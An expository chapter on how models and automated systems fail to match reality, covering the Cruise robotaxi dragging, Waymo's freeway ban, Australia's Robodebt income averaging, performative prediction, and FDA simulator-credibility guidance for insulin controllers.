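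Generated video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. Suppose a ball rolls at a steady 1 m/s, and a network that generates 25 frames a second makes it 2% slower with each frame. No single frame looks wrong, and the whole video might pass for a ball slowing down on carpet. After two seconds, the real ball has travelled 2 m but the generated one only 1.25 m, so a robot that reaches for the predicted position will miss by 75 cm. Biased footage can also cause errors. If nearly all the training videos show successful grasps, the network may generate a successful grasp even when the gripper is in the wrong place.

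Wang and colleagues note that a policy trained on experience generated by a learned model may keep the model's biases after it stops using the model. Developers also use learned simulators to test policies. These tests are less informative if the policy and the simulator learned from the same data, because both may leave out the same things.

### The Cruise collision

A self-driving car has to predict what other people will do, and its predictions matter even after a crash. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian with a Nissan, throwing her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane, and then fled. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her and then dragged her about 6 m.

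Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, analysed the car's data in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the same report to reconstruct the events and is more critical of the car's design. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
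| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
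| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Before the crash, the software tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly. It checked whether either would cross the Cruise car's path but not whether they might hit each other, even though its own predictions of their paths were consistent with a collision. The car also sped up from 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would clear the lane in time. She did, but Koopman argues that accelerating towards a pedestrian leaves less time to deal with surprises and may have broken a California rule on approaching crosswalks.

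The accounts differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent's summary describes the collision as possibly unavoidable, while Koopman cites a later part of the same report to argue that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. At 8.2 m/s, stopping within 6.6 m would have required a deceleration of 5.2 m/s² if the brakes acted instantly, or 6.9 m/s² if they took 0.2 seconds to respond. Most cars can brake that hard on a dry road, so Koopman's claim is plausible, but the car had little time to spare. Human drivers typically take up to 1.5 seconds to react even to an obvious hazard, so a human driver would probably have hit her too.

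The car then started to pull over, which is harder to excuse. Its response to a collision depended partly on where the impact occurred. After a serious frontal impact with a person, it was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a side impact, which the software treated as less severe, it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane, out of traffic. To locate the impact, the software relied on where it had last tracked the person. She was so close that the car's laser sensors detected only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

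The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move even after a side impact, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and it was already pulling over by the time remote staff in Arizona connected to it. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car eventually stopped because her body resisted its motion and made one wheel turn by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her as far as 30 m.

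Pulling over like this is meant to achieve what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, not a guarantee of the lowest possible risk. Pulling over is sensible if nobody is under the car but dangerous if someone is, and the software had no reliable way to tell which was the case.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision, so the system worked as designed, but the design was wrong. The car could have avoided dragging her by staying where it was until a person had checked. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise staff later described tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", but the car did not need to track her through the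 air to stay where it was.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The state said one reason was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging when it met officials the day after the crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 copies of the driverless software and describes an update that would have kept the car stationary. It also estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

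### Dark signals and closed lanes

Waymo runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to much of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

The designers had planned for the cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff of what they had detected, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that replies were delayed.

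A plan like this can work for one car but fail for a fleet. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a power cut raises this to 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that requests help then will wait half an hour for an answer. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem, because the delay depends on how many other cars are requesting help at the same time, which the model leaves out.

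Road works have caused Waymo more persistent trouble. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused its freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen cases of cars driving into closed work zones. It resumed freeway service later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

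California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's concern about "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that an incident on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in other states but kept operating on city streets.

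Both incidents involved a temporary change in where cars were allowed to go. A map made before the roadworks began will show a closed lane as open, so the car has to recognise the closure from cones, signs and barriers. A police operation to hold back traffic is harder to recognise, because the lanes ahead of the police are empty and look safe. A car that represents the police vehicles only as slow traffic may well overtake them.

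### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents might suggest. In September 2026, the company reported that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction (quoted in Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles and notes that the difference was even larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

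The company did this analysis itself, and the result depends on how it estimates what human drivers would have done on the same roads. But an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, while human drivers had 4.06.

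Real miles also have an advantage over simulated ones because they include whatever the designers left out, as often as the cars encountered it. The average is therefore good evidence that the fleet injures fewer people overall than human drivers do. It also suggests that restricting the cars would lead to more injuries if their passengers travelled with human drivers instead.

The average is a poor measure of safety in any particular rare situation. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves an unusual hazard, or about 27,000 of Waymo's 271 million miles. Human drivers would have about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars were 50 times as dangerous as human drivers on those miles, they would have about 5. Adding 5 crashes to the total of 185 would lower the overall reduction only from 82% to 81.5%.

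Some hazards are so rare that a fleet may never have encountered them. If a collision like Cruise's happens once every 10 to 100 million miles, a fleet that has driven 5 million miles has a 61% to 95% chance of never having had one. The average can also change with driving conditions, for example when a company expands from city streets to freeways or starts operating in snow.

An injury rate also leaves out failures that happen to hurt nobody. The three cars that drove into the closure on Route 101 did not count toward it, although workers could have been in their way. The rate doesn't show whether failures tend to happen together, either. Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes at different times, cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake in the same place, or all stop during the same power cut.

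The Department of Motor Vehicles wants proof that Waymo's driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets the cars back on the freeways. Waymo would need to test those situations directly, because even another 271 million ordinary miles might include very few of them.

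## What do automated decisions about people leave out?

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt looked for people who had received too much social security because they had under-reported their wages. Its calculation ignored that many recipients did not earn the same amount every fortnight. Such variation is very common, unlike the overlooked hazards that a driverless car can travel millions of miles without meeting. Government lawyers had pointed out the problem before the scheme began.

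### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia pays social security by the fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight. The tax records that Robodebt used gave only the total that an employer had paid someone over a period, which could be the whole financial year. The government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) to find out what had gone wrong. The overview of its report, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints at length, describes these steps:

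1. The Department of Human Services compared the employer's total with the income the person had declared. If the two differed, it told the person to go online and explain.
2. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the total, the program divided the total equally among the fortnights in the period.
3. If the averaged income was high enough to reduce the person's benefit in any fortnight, the program treated the difference as an overpayment and raised a debt. It could also add a 10% penalty.

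Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and then loses her job. She receives a benefit from January to June and correctly declares no income, so she owes nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and the program assigns her $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. To keep the arithmetic simple, say the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The program calculates that she should have received $50 a fortnight instead of $500, which over 13 fortnights produces a debt of $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty.

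If her employer had recorded that the job ended in December, the program would have assigned all her wages to the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. Annual income has the same defect as total cholesterol, because many patterns of earnings add up to the same total but lead to different entitlements.

Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the government's data for the royal commission, warned about averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. He points out in an article for Austaxpolicy that the assumption of steady earnings was especially unlikely to be true of students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Someone who finishes a degree in November and starts work in January has studied and earned a salary in the same tax year.

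### What officials knew

Nobody at Thule had planned for the moon, but Robodebt's designers had written advice from late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. It came from lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. Ministers approved a package that they expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

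The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people. One of the two officials intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while the department was helping to prepare the cabinet submission. The other intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman's report accepted the calculation, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

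People who appealed to a tribunal sometimes won because it found that averaged income could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that they could not establish a debt without other evidence.

### The people affected, and the redress

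Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system, had debts based on averaging.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) states that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. That is roughly $4,100 per person. The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid, but averaging their incomes could not show which ones or by how much.

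The royal commission found that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Some first heard of a debt from a debt collector. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia described letters from people who had suffered hardship and anxiety and felt ashamed at being branded "welfare cheats". One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after a demand for money he did not owe. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with Robodebt claims.

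In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. It paid a further $112 million under a 2021 settlement. Documents that the royal commission made public led to a second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026. It is worth up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. People who had money taken from them can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving a loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which can award up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Relatives and others close to someone who died can also claim in some circumstances.

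About 125,000 people have registered. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that they would receive their money before the end of 2026, but the court projected February 2027 for fixed payments and July 2028 for individual assessments.

Estimates of the cost to the government vary widely. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) gives more than $2.4 billion, which is close to the sum of the two settlements and all $1.763 billion of the withdrawn debts. If SBS calculated it that way, the figure is too high, because the government was never entitled to most of the withdrawn debts. AIhub's *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) gives $565 million, but it predates the second settlement. By either estimate, the scheme lost money instead of saving $1.7 billion.

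### Five abstraction traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "abstraction traps", mistakes that computer scientists make when they separate a technical system from its social setting. The paper is about attempts to make machine learning fair, but all five traps also apply to Robodebt, which did not learn from data.

The framing trap is to model only part of the system in which a goal such as fairness has to hold. Robodebt's program used tax data and people's replies, but did not account for whether the letters arrived. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses, or through online accounts they might no longer check, and only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots contacted the department. The program could not distinguish someone who had no explanation from someone who had never seen the letter. This was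 a fault in the model, but the department could have noticed it from the pilot figures.

People fall into the portability trap when they reuse a tool in a setting it was not designed for. Staff had used the comparison between tax and benefit records to choose which files to check, so a misleading discrepancy wasted some of an officer's time. Robodebt used much the same comparison to establish debts. The institution was at fault because it did not validate the comparison for this new use.

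In the formalism trap, a formula stands in for a social or legal concept that it cannot fully capture. Under Australian law, a debt depended on evidence of what the person had earned each fortnight. Robodebt replaced this evidence with a subtraction. Payslips would have corrected the numbers, so to that extent the fault was in the model. But Robodebt also made people disprove debts up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. A more accurate formula would not determine who has to prove a debt, which is a question about the institution's powers.

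The ripple effect trap is to ignore how a new technology changes the behaviour of the people around it. Some recipients logged on and confirmed their annual income total because it was correct. Nobody had warned them that the program would then count some of that money in fortnights when they had no work. The designers' model did not include this reaction. The institution was responsible for another reaction when it left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. It later had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries.

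Solutionism is the assumption that technology offers the best answer. According to the royal commission, earlier checks by staff had probably recovered most of the money overpaid in those years. Automation was therefore a poor investment even before anyone wrote the program, and it was the institution that decided to go ahead.

Clarke draws a similar line in a case study of Robodebt, which lists poor data-matching and faulty inference separately from inadequate legal foundations.

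### Would a better model have helped?

Many computer scientists accept these criticisms but think formal models can help answer them. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that computing can be useful partly because it requires people to define a social problem explicitly, which gives others something definite to dispute. Robodebt offers some support for this. The rule "If someone does not reply, assume equal earnings every fortnight" is easy to challenge once it is stated, but the officials who wrote the cabinet proposal left it out.

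A better model would also have calculated the debts correctly. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, so an accurate calculation no longer depends on old payslips. But accurate data would not have made officials disclose legal advice or act on tribunal decisions. The royal commission recommended publishing the rules behind automated decisions and giving people a clear way to seek review. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

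Formal methods have made the most progress with ripple effects, since mathematicians can include people's reactions in the model.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that results when an institution acts on a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is

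PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z is drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a person's characteristics and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of the prediction's error. Because θ appears in both places, changing the model changes the predictions and also the facts that they have to match.

Institutions usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own results gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

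ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ, which gives it a clear minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. For a model that predicts a single rate and uses squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1, which means a one-point change in the prediction must move the outcome by less than one point.

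Suppose 4% of a group of borrowers would default at a lender's basic interest rate. The lender adds one percentage point of interest for each point of default risk it predicts, and each extra point of interest raises the default rate by half a point. The actual default rate is therefore 4% plus half the predicted rate, and ε is 0.5.

| Round of training | Predicted default rate | Extra interest (points) | Actual default rate |
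|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4 | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 6 | 7% |
| 3 | 7% | 7 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 7.5 | 7.75% |
| Eventually | 8% | 8 | 8% |

If each percentage point of interest raised the default rate by 1.2 points instead, ε would be 1.2. The predictions would go from 4% to 8.8% to 14.6% and keep rising until everyone defaulted.

In the stable case, the lender's final prediction is exactly right, so comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal no problem. Yet half the defaults happen only because of the extra interest. The stable model also isn't the best one by the lender's own measure, average squared error. Its error is 0.074, while a model that predicted no defaults would have an error of 0.04, because the lender would charge only the basic rate and fewer people would default. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models must be close together when the effect on the data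 is weak enough, but the effect here is too strong for that result to apply.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that it is always possible to find well-calibrated predictions, even when the predictions influence the outcomes. But it gives examples in which such predictions match the average outcomes perfectly and explain none of the differences between people.

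Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) discusses German job centres, where people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment are more likely to get training. Suppose a group has a 60% risk, training reduces it to 40%, and the centre trains everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. The next set of records will show a risk of 40%. A program that learns from those records, without data on who was trained, will predict 40%, the centre will stop the training, and the risk will return to 60%. Updating the program with new records never produces a stable prediction, because a small change in the prediction across the 50% threshold causes a large change in the outcome.

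### Tests with real data

Many experiments on performative prediction combine real records with simulated reactions to the predictions. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) does this with credit records and Californian census data. When the simulated effect of predictions on outcomes was weak, ordinary training did about as well as a method that allowed for the effect. When the effect was strong, the method that allowed for it did better and could reach almost perfect accuracy, because its predictions made the predicted outcomes certain. A lender's model could predict defaults and then cause them, so high accuracy is poor evidence that such a model does any good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that firms with enough influence could use predictive models to steer people towards whatever is most profitable.

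In an example from *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a lender's refusal of a loan may raise the applicant's risk of bankruptcy. To measure how strong this effect is, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same people after a different prediction. Records of past decisions alone aren't enough, because they show only what happened after the decision the lender made. The paper proposes detecting the effect through deliberate interventions.

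Even a randomised trial can mislead if people compete for the same places. Suppose 200 pupils apply to a school with 100 places, and half of them receive advice that strengthens their applications. Without the advice, 50 pupils from each half would get in. With it, 60 advised pupils and 40 others get in. The trial shows a difference of 20 places, although the advised pupils gained only 10 and the others lost 10.

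*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) describes a project that recommended high schools to pupils in New York City. The city assigns places by a known procedure, so the researchers could simulate which pupils would get into which schools from a given set of applications. This let them estimate how the recommendations affected other pupils' chances and adjust the recommendations to avoid overcrowding popular schools. Lenders and job centres have no such procedure for predicting how a borrower or a jobseeker will react.

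## How do engineers find out how wrong a model is?

Engineers have to check their models of human bodies, roads and robots against measurements because, unlike New York's school admissions, these systems don't follow a published procedure.

### Predict, measure, compare

To validate a model, engineers first choose the quantity that matters for the decision. They predict it with the model, measure it in cases they did not use to build the model, and compare the difference between prediction and measurement with the measurement error.

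Suppose a warehouse robot has to stop before it reaches a person. Its engineers use this model:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

The engineers estimate a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1.25 m/s² from runs with an empty robot at up to 0.8 m/s. At 1 m/s, the model predicts a stopping distance of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 m. They then make 16 new stops at that speed with a normal load, and the stopping distance averages 0.56 m.

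The individual stops have a standard deviation of 4 cm, so the average of 16 is uncertain by 4 ÷ √16 = 1 cm. The cameras that track the robot could also be off by 1 cm in the same direction every time. The combined uncertainty is √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 cm, and doubling it gives a range that should contain the true error about 95% of the time. The model's prediction is therefore too short by 6 cm, give or take 2.8 cm.

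An error of 3 to 9 cm is harmless if the robot starts braking 2 m from a person, but not if it has to stop 5 cm from a shelf. In either case, the average may be the wrong quantity to check, because about one stop in 40 would be longer than 64 cm, and long stops are the ones that hurt people.

If the engineers had tested the model on the runs with the empty robot, it would have looked more accurate than it is, because they chose the delay and deceleration to fit those runs. Poor measurements can also hide an error. With cameras that could be off by 5 cm, the model's error could be anywhere from −4 to 16 cm. That range includes zero, so the engineers could not show that the model was wrong, but they would have no reason to call it accurate either.

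### Virtual patients in place of animals

Developers of automated insulin systems used to test their control programs on animals before trying them on people. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the FDA first accepted a simulator in place of those animal trials in 2008. The simulator, usually called UVA/Padova, came from the Universities of Virginia and Padova.

The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each patient is a set of numbers for the same equations, which describe how glucose and insulin move through the stomach, gut and blood. The developers drew the numbers from distributions meant to match real people with type 1 diabetes. A simulated sensor measures the patient's glucose with realistic errors, the control program under test chooses a dose, and a simulated pump delivers it. Simulating a day takes less than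 two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*.

The developers had compared the virtual patients with real ones in three ways. They checked that the effect of a unit of insulin varied among virtual patients about as much as it does among real ones. They also used the simulation to reproduce the glucose levels of children in earlier clinical studies, and of adults in studies where researchers deliberately lowered their glucose.

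The FDA let the simulator replace animals, which are themselves imperfect models of people with diabetes, but developers still had to run human trials. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in patients. It recommends using the simulator to try extreme situations, check that a program is stable and rule out poor designs.

The 2008 and 2013 versions also left out changes in insulin needs over the day, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Many people need more insulin in the morning than later in the day, partly because of the "dawn phenomenon", an early-morning rise in glucose.

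Suppose a woman needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate at lunch but 1 unit for every 8 g at breakfast. For a 60 g meal, she needs 6 units at lunch and 7.5 at breakfast. A program tuned on the early simulator might give her 6 units both times. If each unit lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, her glucose after breakfast would be 60 mg/dL too high until the program corrected it.

A 2017 version of the simulator added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. Its developers set these changes using experiments that tracked people's glucose with three chemical tracers as they ate meals. The simulated days closely matched readings from real patients' sensors. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the change as extending the simulator's "domain of validity" from one meal to several.

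Updating a simulator helps only those who use the new version. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version that assumes insulin sensitivity does not follow a daily rhythm, and acknowledges that this limits what its simulations of several meals can show. Even the newest version will not reveal a hazard, such as torn tubing or a drug that distorts the sensor's readings, unless someone thinks to add it.

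### Deciding how much evidence a model needs

No simulator is valid for every use, so developers need a way to decide what to check for a particular one. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40 (for verification and validation), a method for doing this with medical devices. The FDA built a nine-step procedure on it, which Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, describes in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*.

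An insulin controller shows how the steps work. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes one that combines reinforcement learning with model-based planning. The researchers tested it on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children in Simglucose, a free reimplementation of the UVA/Padova simulator. Suppose they want to try it on real adults in hospital.

The developers first state the decision they face as a **question of interest**. It has to be about the real world and narrower than "Is the device safe?" Here it could be "Can adults with type 1 diabetes use this controller for one night in hospital without dangerously low glucose?"

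They then define the model's context of use, which covers what they will use the model for and what other evidence they will use. In this case, the simulator predicts overnight glucose, and laboratory tests show whether the pump delivers the doses the program commands.

**Model risk** combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. The simulator's influence is high, because nothing else shows how the controller's doses would affect a patient. A wrong decision could cause a seizure or coma, but nurses check the patient's blood through the night, which makes that less likely. The consequence might therefore rate as medium, and the overall risk as medium or high. If the developers used the same simulations to justify unsupervised use at home, the consequence and the overall risk would both rate as high.

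The developers next choose evidence to match the risk. The FDA recognises eight kinds, including checks of the code, laboratory tests, comparisons with individual patients and comparisons with whole populations. For each kind, developers define levels of thoroughness and choose which one to aim for. The levels for a laboratory test could be one sample, several samples or enough samples for a statistical conclusion.

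For this controller, engineers would first check that Simglucose gives the same results as the original simulator, since the FDA's 2008 acceptance did not cover later copies. They would also rerun it with smaller time steps to see whether the results change. Then they would compare simulated nights with sensor records from enough real adults to support a statistical conclusion.

That comparison would probably reveal a problem, because the trial would end in the early morning and Simglucose reproduces the 2008 version, which has no dawn phenomenon. Ten virtual adults is also a small sample. If one adult in 20 reacts unusually strongly to insulin, a random group of ten has a 60% chance of including nobody who does.

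**Adequacy.** Before collecting the evidence, the developers explain why the expected results would be enough, and they can ask the FDA to comment on the plan. Afterwards they judge whether the actual results are enough. Suppose the simulator's predictions are usually within 15 mg/dL of the real values and the danger line is 70. A predicted minimum of 95 leaves a margin for that error, but if the predicted minimum is 75, the real one could be below 70. Finally, the developers write a report on the model's credibility, separate from the one on the simulation results.

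The procedure sets no passing threshold. The developers rate the risk and propose the evidence, and a reviewer decides whether to agree. The procedure also doesn't identify hazards for them. If nobody thinks of the dawn phenomenon, an early-morning rise in blood sugar, and the patient records stop at midnight, every step can look complete even though nobody checked how the model handles that rise.

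### The FDA's guidance on simulation and AI

FDA's final guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) applies to models based on physics or known mechanisms. Pathmanathan notes that it excludes models that consist only of statistics or machine learning. The guidance would therefore cover the simulator in the insulin example but not the learned part of the controller.

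FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) extends these ideas to AI in drug development. It proposes seven steps, the first three of which (question, context and risk) are based on V&V 40, and illustrates the steps with two imaginary drugs.

Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. An AI model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence on the decision and the consequence of an error are both high, so the model risk is high. For Drug B, an AI system checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right volume. A wrong volume would also be serious, but staff independently measure a sample from every batch, so the AI has little influence and its risk is medium.

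The Drug B example shows that a developer can lower a model's risk without making the model more accurate, by adding a check that does not depend on it. However, the check has to be able to find the same faults. Testing a sample from each batch will reveal a machine that underfills every vial, but may well miss a machine that underfills one in a thousand.

This guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, more than a year after the public comment period closed, according to Henderson in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. The FDA has many cases to apply it to, since the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* counts more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023.

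The broader *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), an international guideline that FDA adopted in June, is already final. It adapts V&V 40 for all models used in drug development, including machine learning. Its rule for combining the ratings is looser. If influence and consequence differ, developers may base the overall risk on whichever matters more, as long as they justify the choice. A developer could therefore rate the system for Drug B as high risk under one document and medium under the other.

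Guidance for medical devices that contain AI, such as a learned insulin controller, is less settled. The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025, and MedTech Dive later listed it among documents that the agency might finish if it had the resources. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). FDA (2026) explains that a presidential order now has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so readers may need to use the new term to find newer documents.

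### Real controllers in simulated traffic

Engineers can also make a test more realistic by replacing part of the simulation with the real thing. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect the real controller to a simulated world. For a traffic signal, a computer simulates the vehicles and sends the controller the data that road detectors would send. The controller sets the lights, and the computer moves the simulated cars in response. The controller runs on its own clock, so an hour of simulated traffic takes an hour to test.

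The 2026 Sim2Signal benchmark includes another fault that such a test could reveal, besides delays before the lights change. American signal controllers use standard rules about which green lights can follow which, and for how long, whereas traffic simulators usually allow any change. Al Rafi and colleagues added these rules to their simulated junctions in Tempe and Bullhead City. Some versions of the rules blocked about 43% of the possible changes. When a learned policy selected a forbidden change, the simulated controller kept the current lights. This did less harm than most other faults they tested.

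Al Rafi and colleagues did not connect a physical controller, so they could test only the rules and delays they knew about and had programmed. A real controller applies all its rules, including any the researchers didn't know about. They mention earlier projects that ran learned control on commercial controllers, but note that each was built for one site and tested as a whole, which makes it hard to tell which improvements helped.

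The same idea works for automated insulin delivery. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* notes that ordinary software tests check individual functions and the connections between them, but not how the whole program interacts with a patient's metabolism. It proposes connecting the control program to simulated patients. Adding the real pump and phone would test still more. The iPhone app that drained the batteries of Tandem's pumps would have passed any test with a simulated battery that ignored Bluetooth traffic. A test with the actual phone and pump might have caught the fault, if it had run long enough and the app had crashed.

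Everything outside the hardware still comes from a model. If the computer reports every arriving bicycle to the traffic controller, the test will not show that the loop in the road fails to detect bicycles.

### Predicting a robot's real scores

Robotics researchers often test a policy in only 20 to 40 real trials, because someone has to reset the scene each time. Simulated trials take less effort, but their results are biased. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues combine real and simulated trials with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. Astronomers can use the same method to count spiral galaxies. A program classifies all the images, people classify a small random sample, and the astronomers use the differences between the two sets of classifications in that sample to correct the program's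 total.

For robots, the researchers run some scenes both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. Then

estimated real score = average simulated score in all scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired scenes.

Suppose a robot averages 0.55 in 60 real scenes, 0.65 in simulated copies of those scenes, and 0.70 across several hundred simulated scenes. The simulator overestimates the robot's average by 0.10 in the 60 matched scenes, so subtracting 0.10 from 0.70 gives an estimated real-world average of 0.60. This is higher than the measured real average because the 60 scenes appear to be harder than usual, since their copies averaged less than the larger simulated set.

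Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. An attempt scored 0 if the arm failed to grasp the object, 1 if it put the object in the right place, and something in between for partial success. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 paired results and up to 700 extra simulations for the first policy, or about 2,100 for π0.

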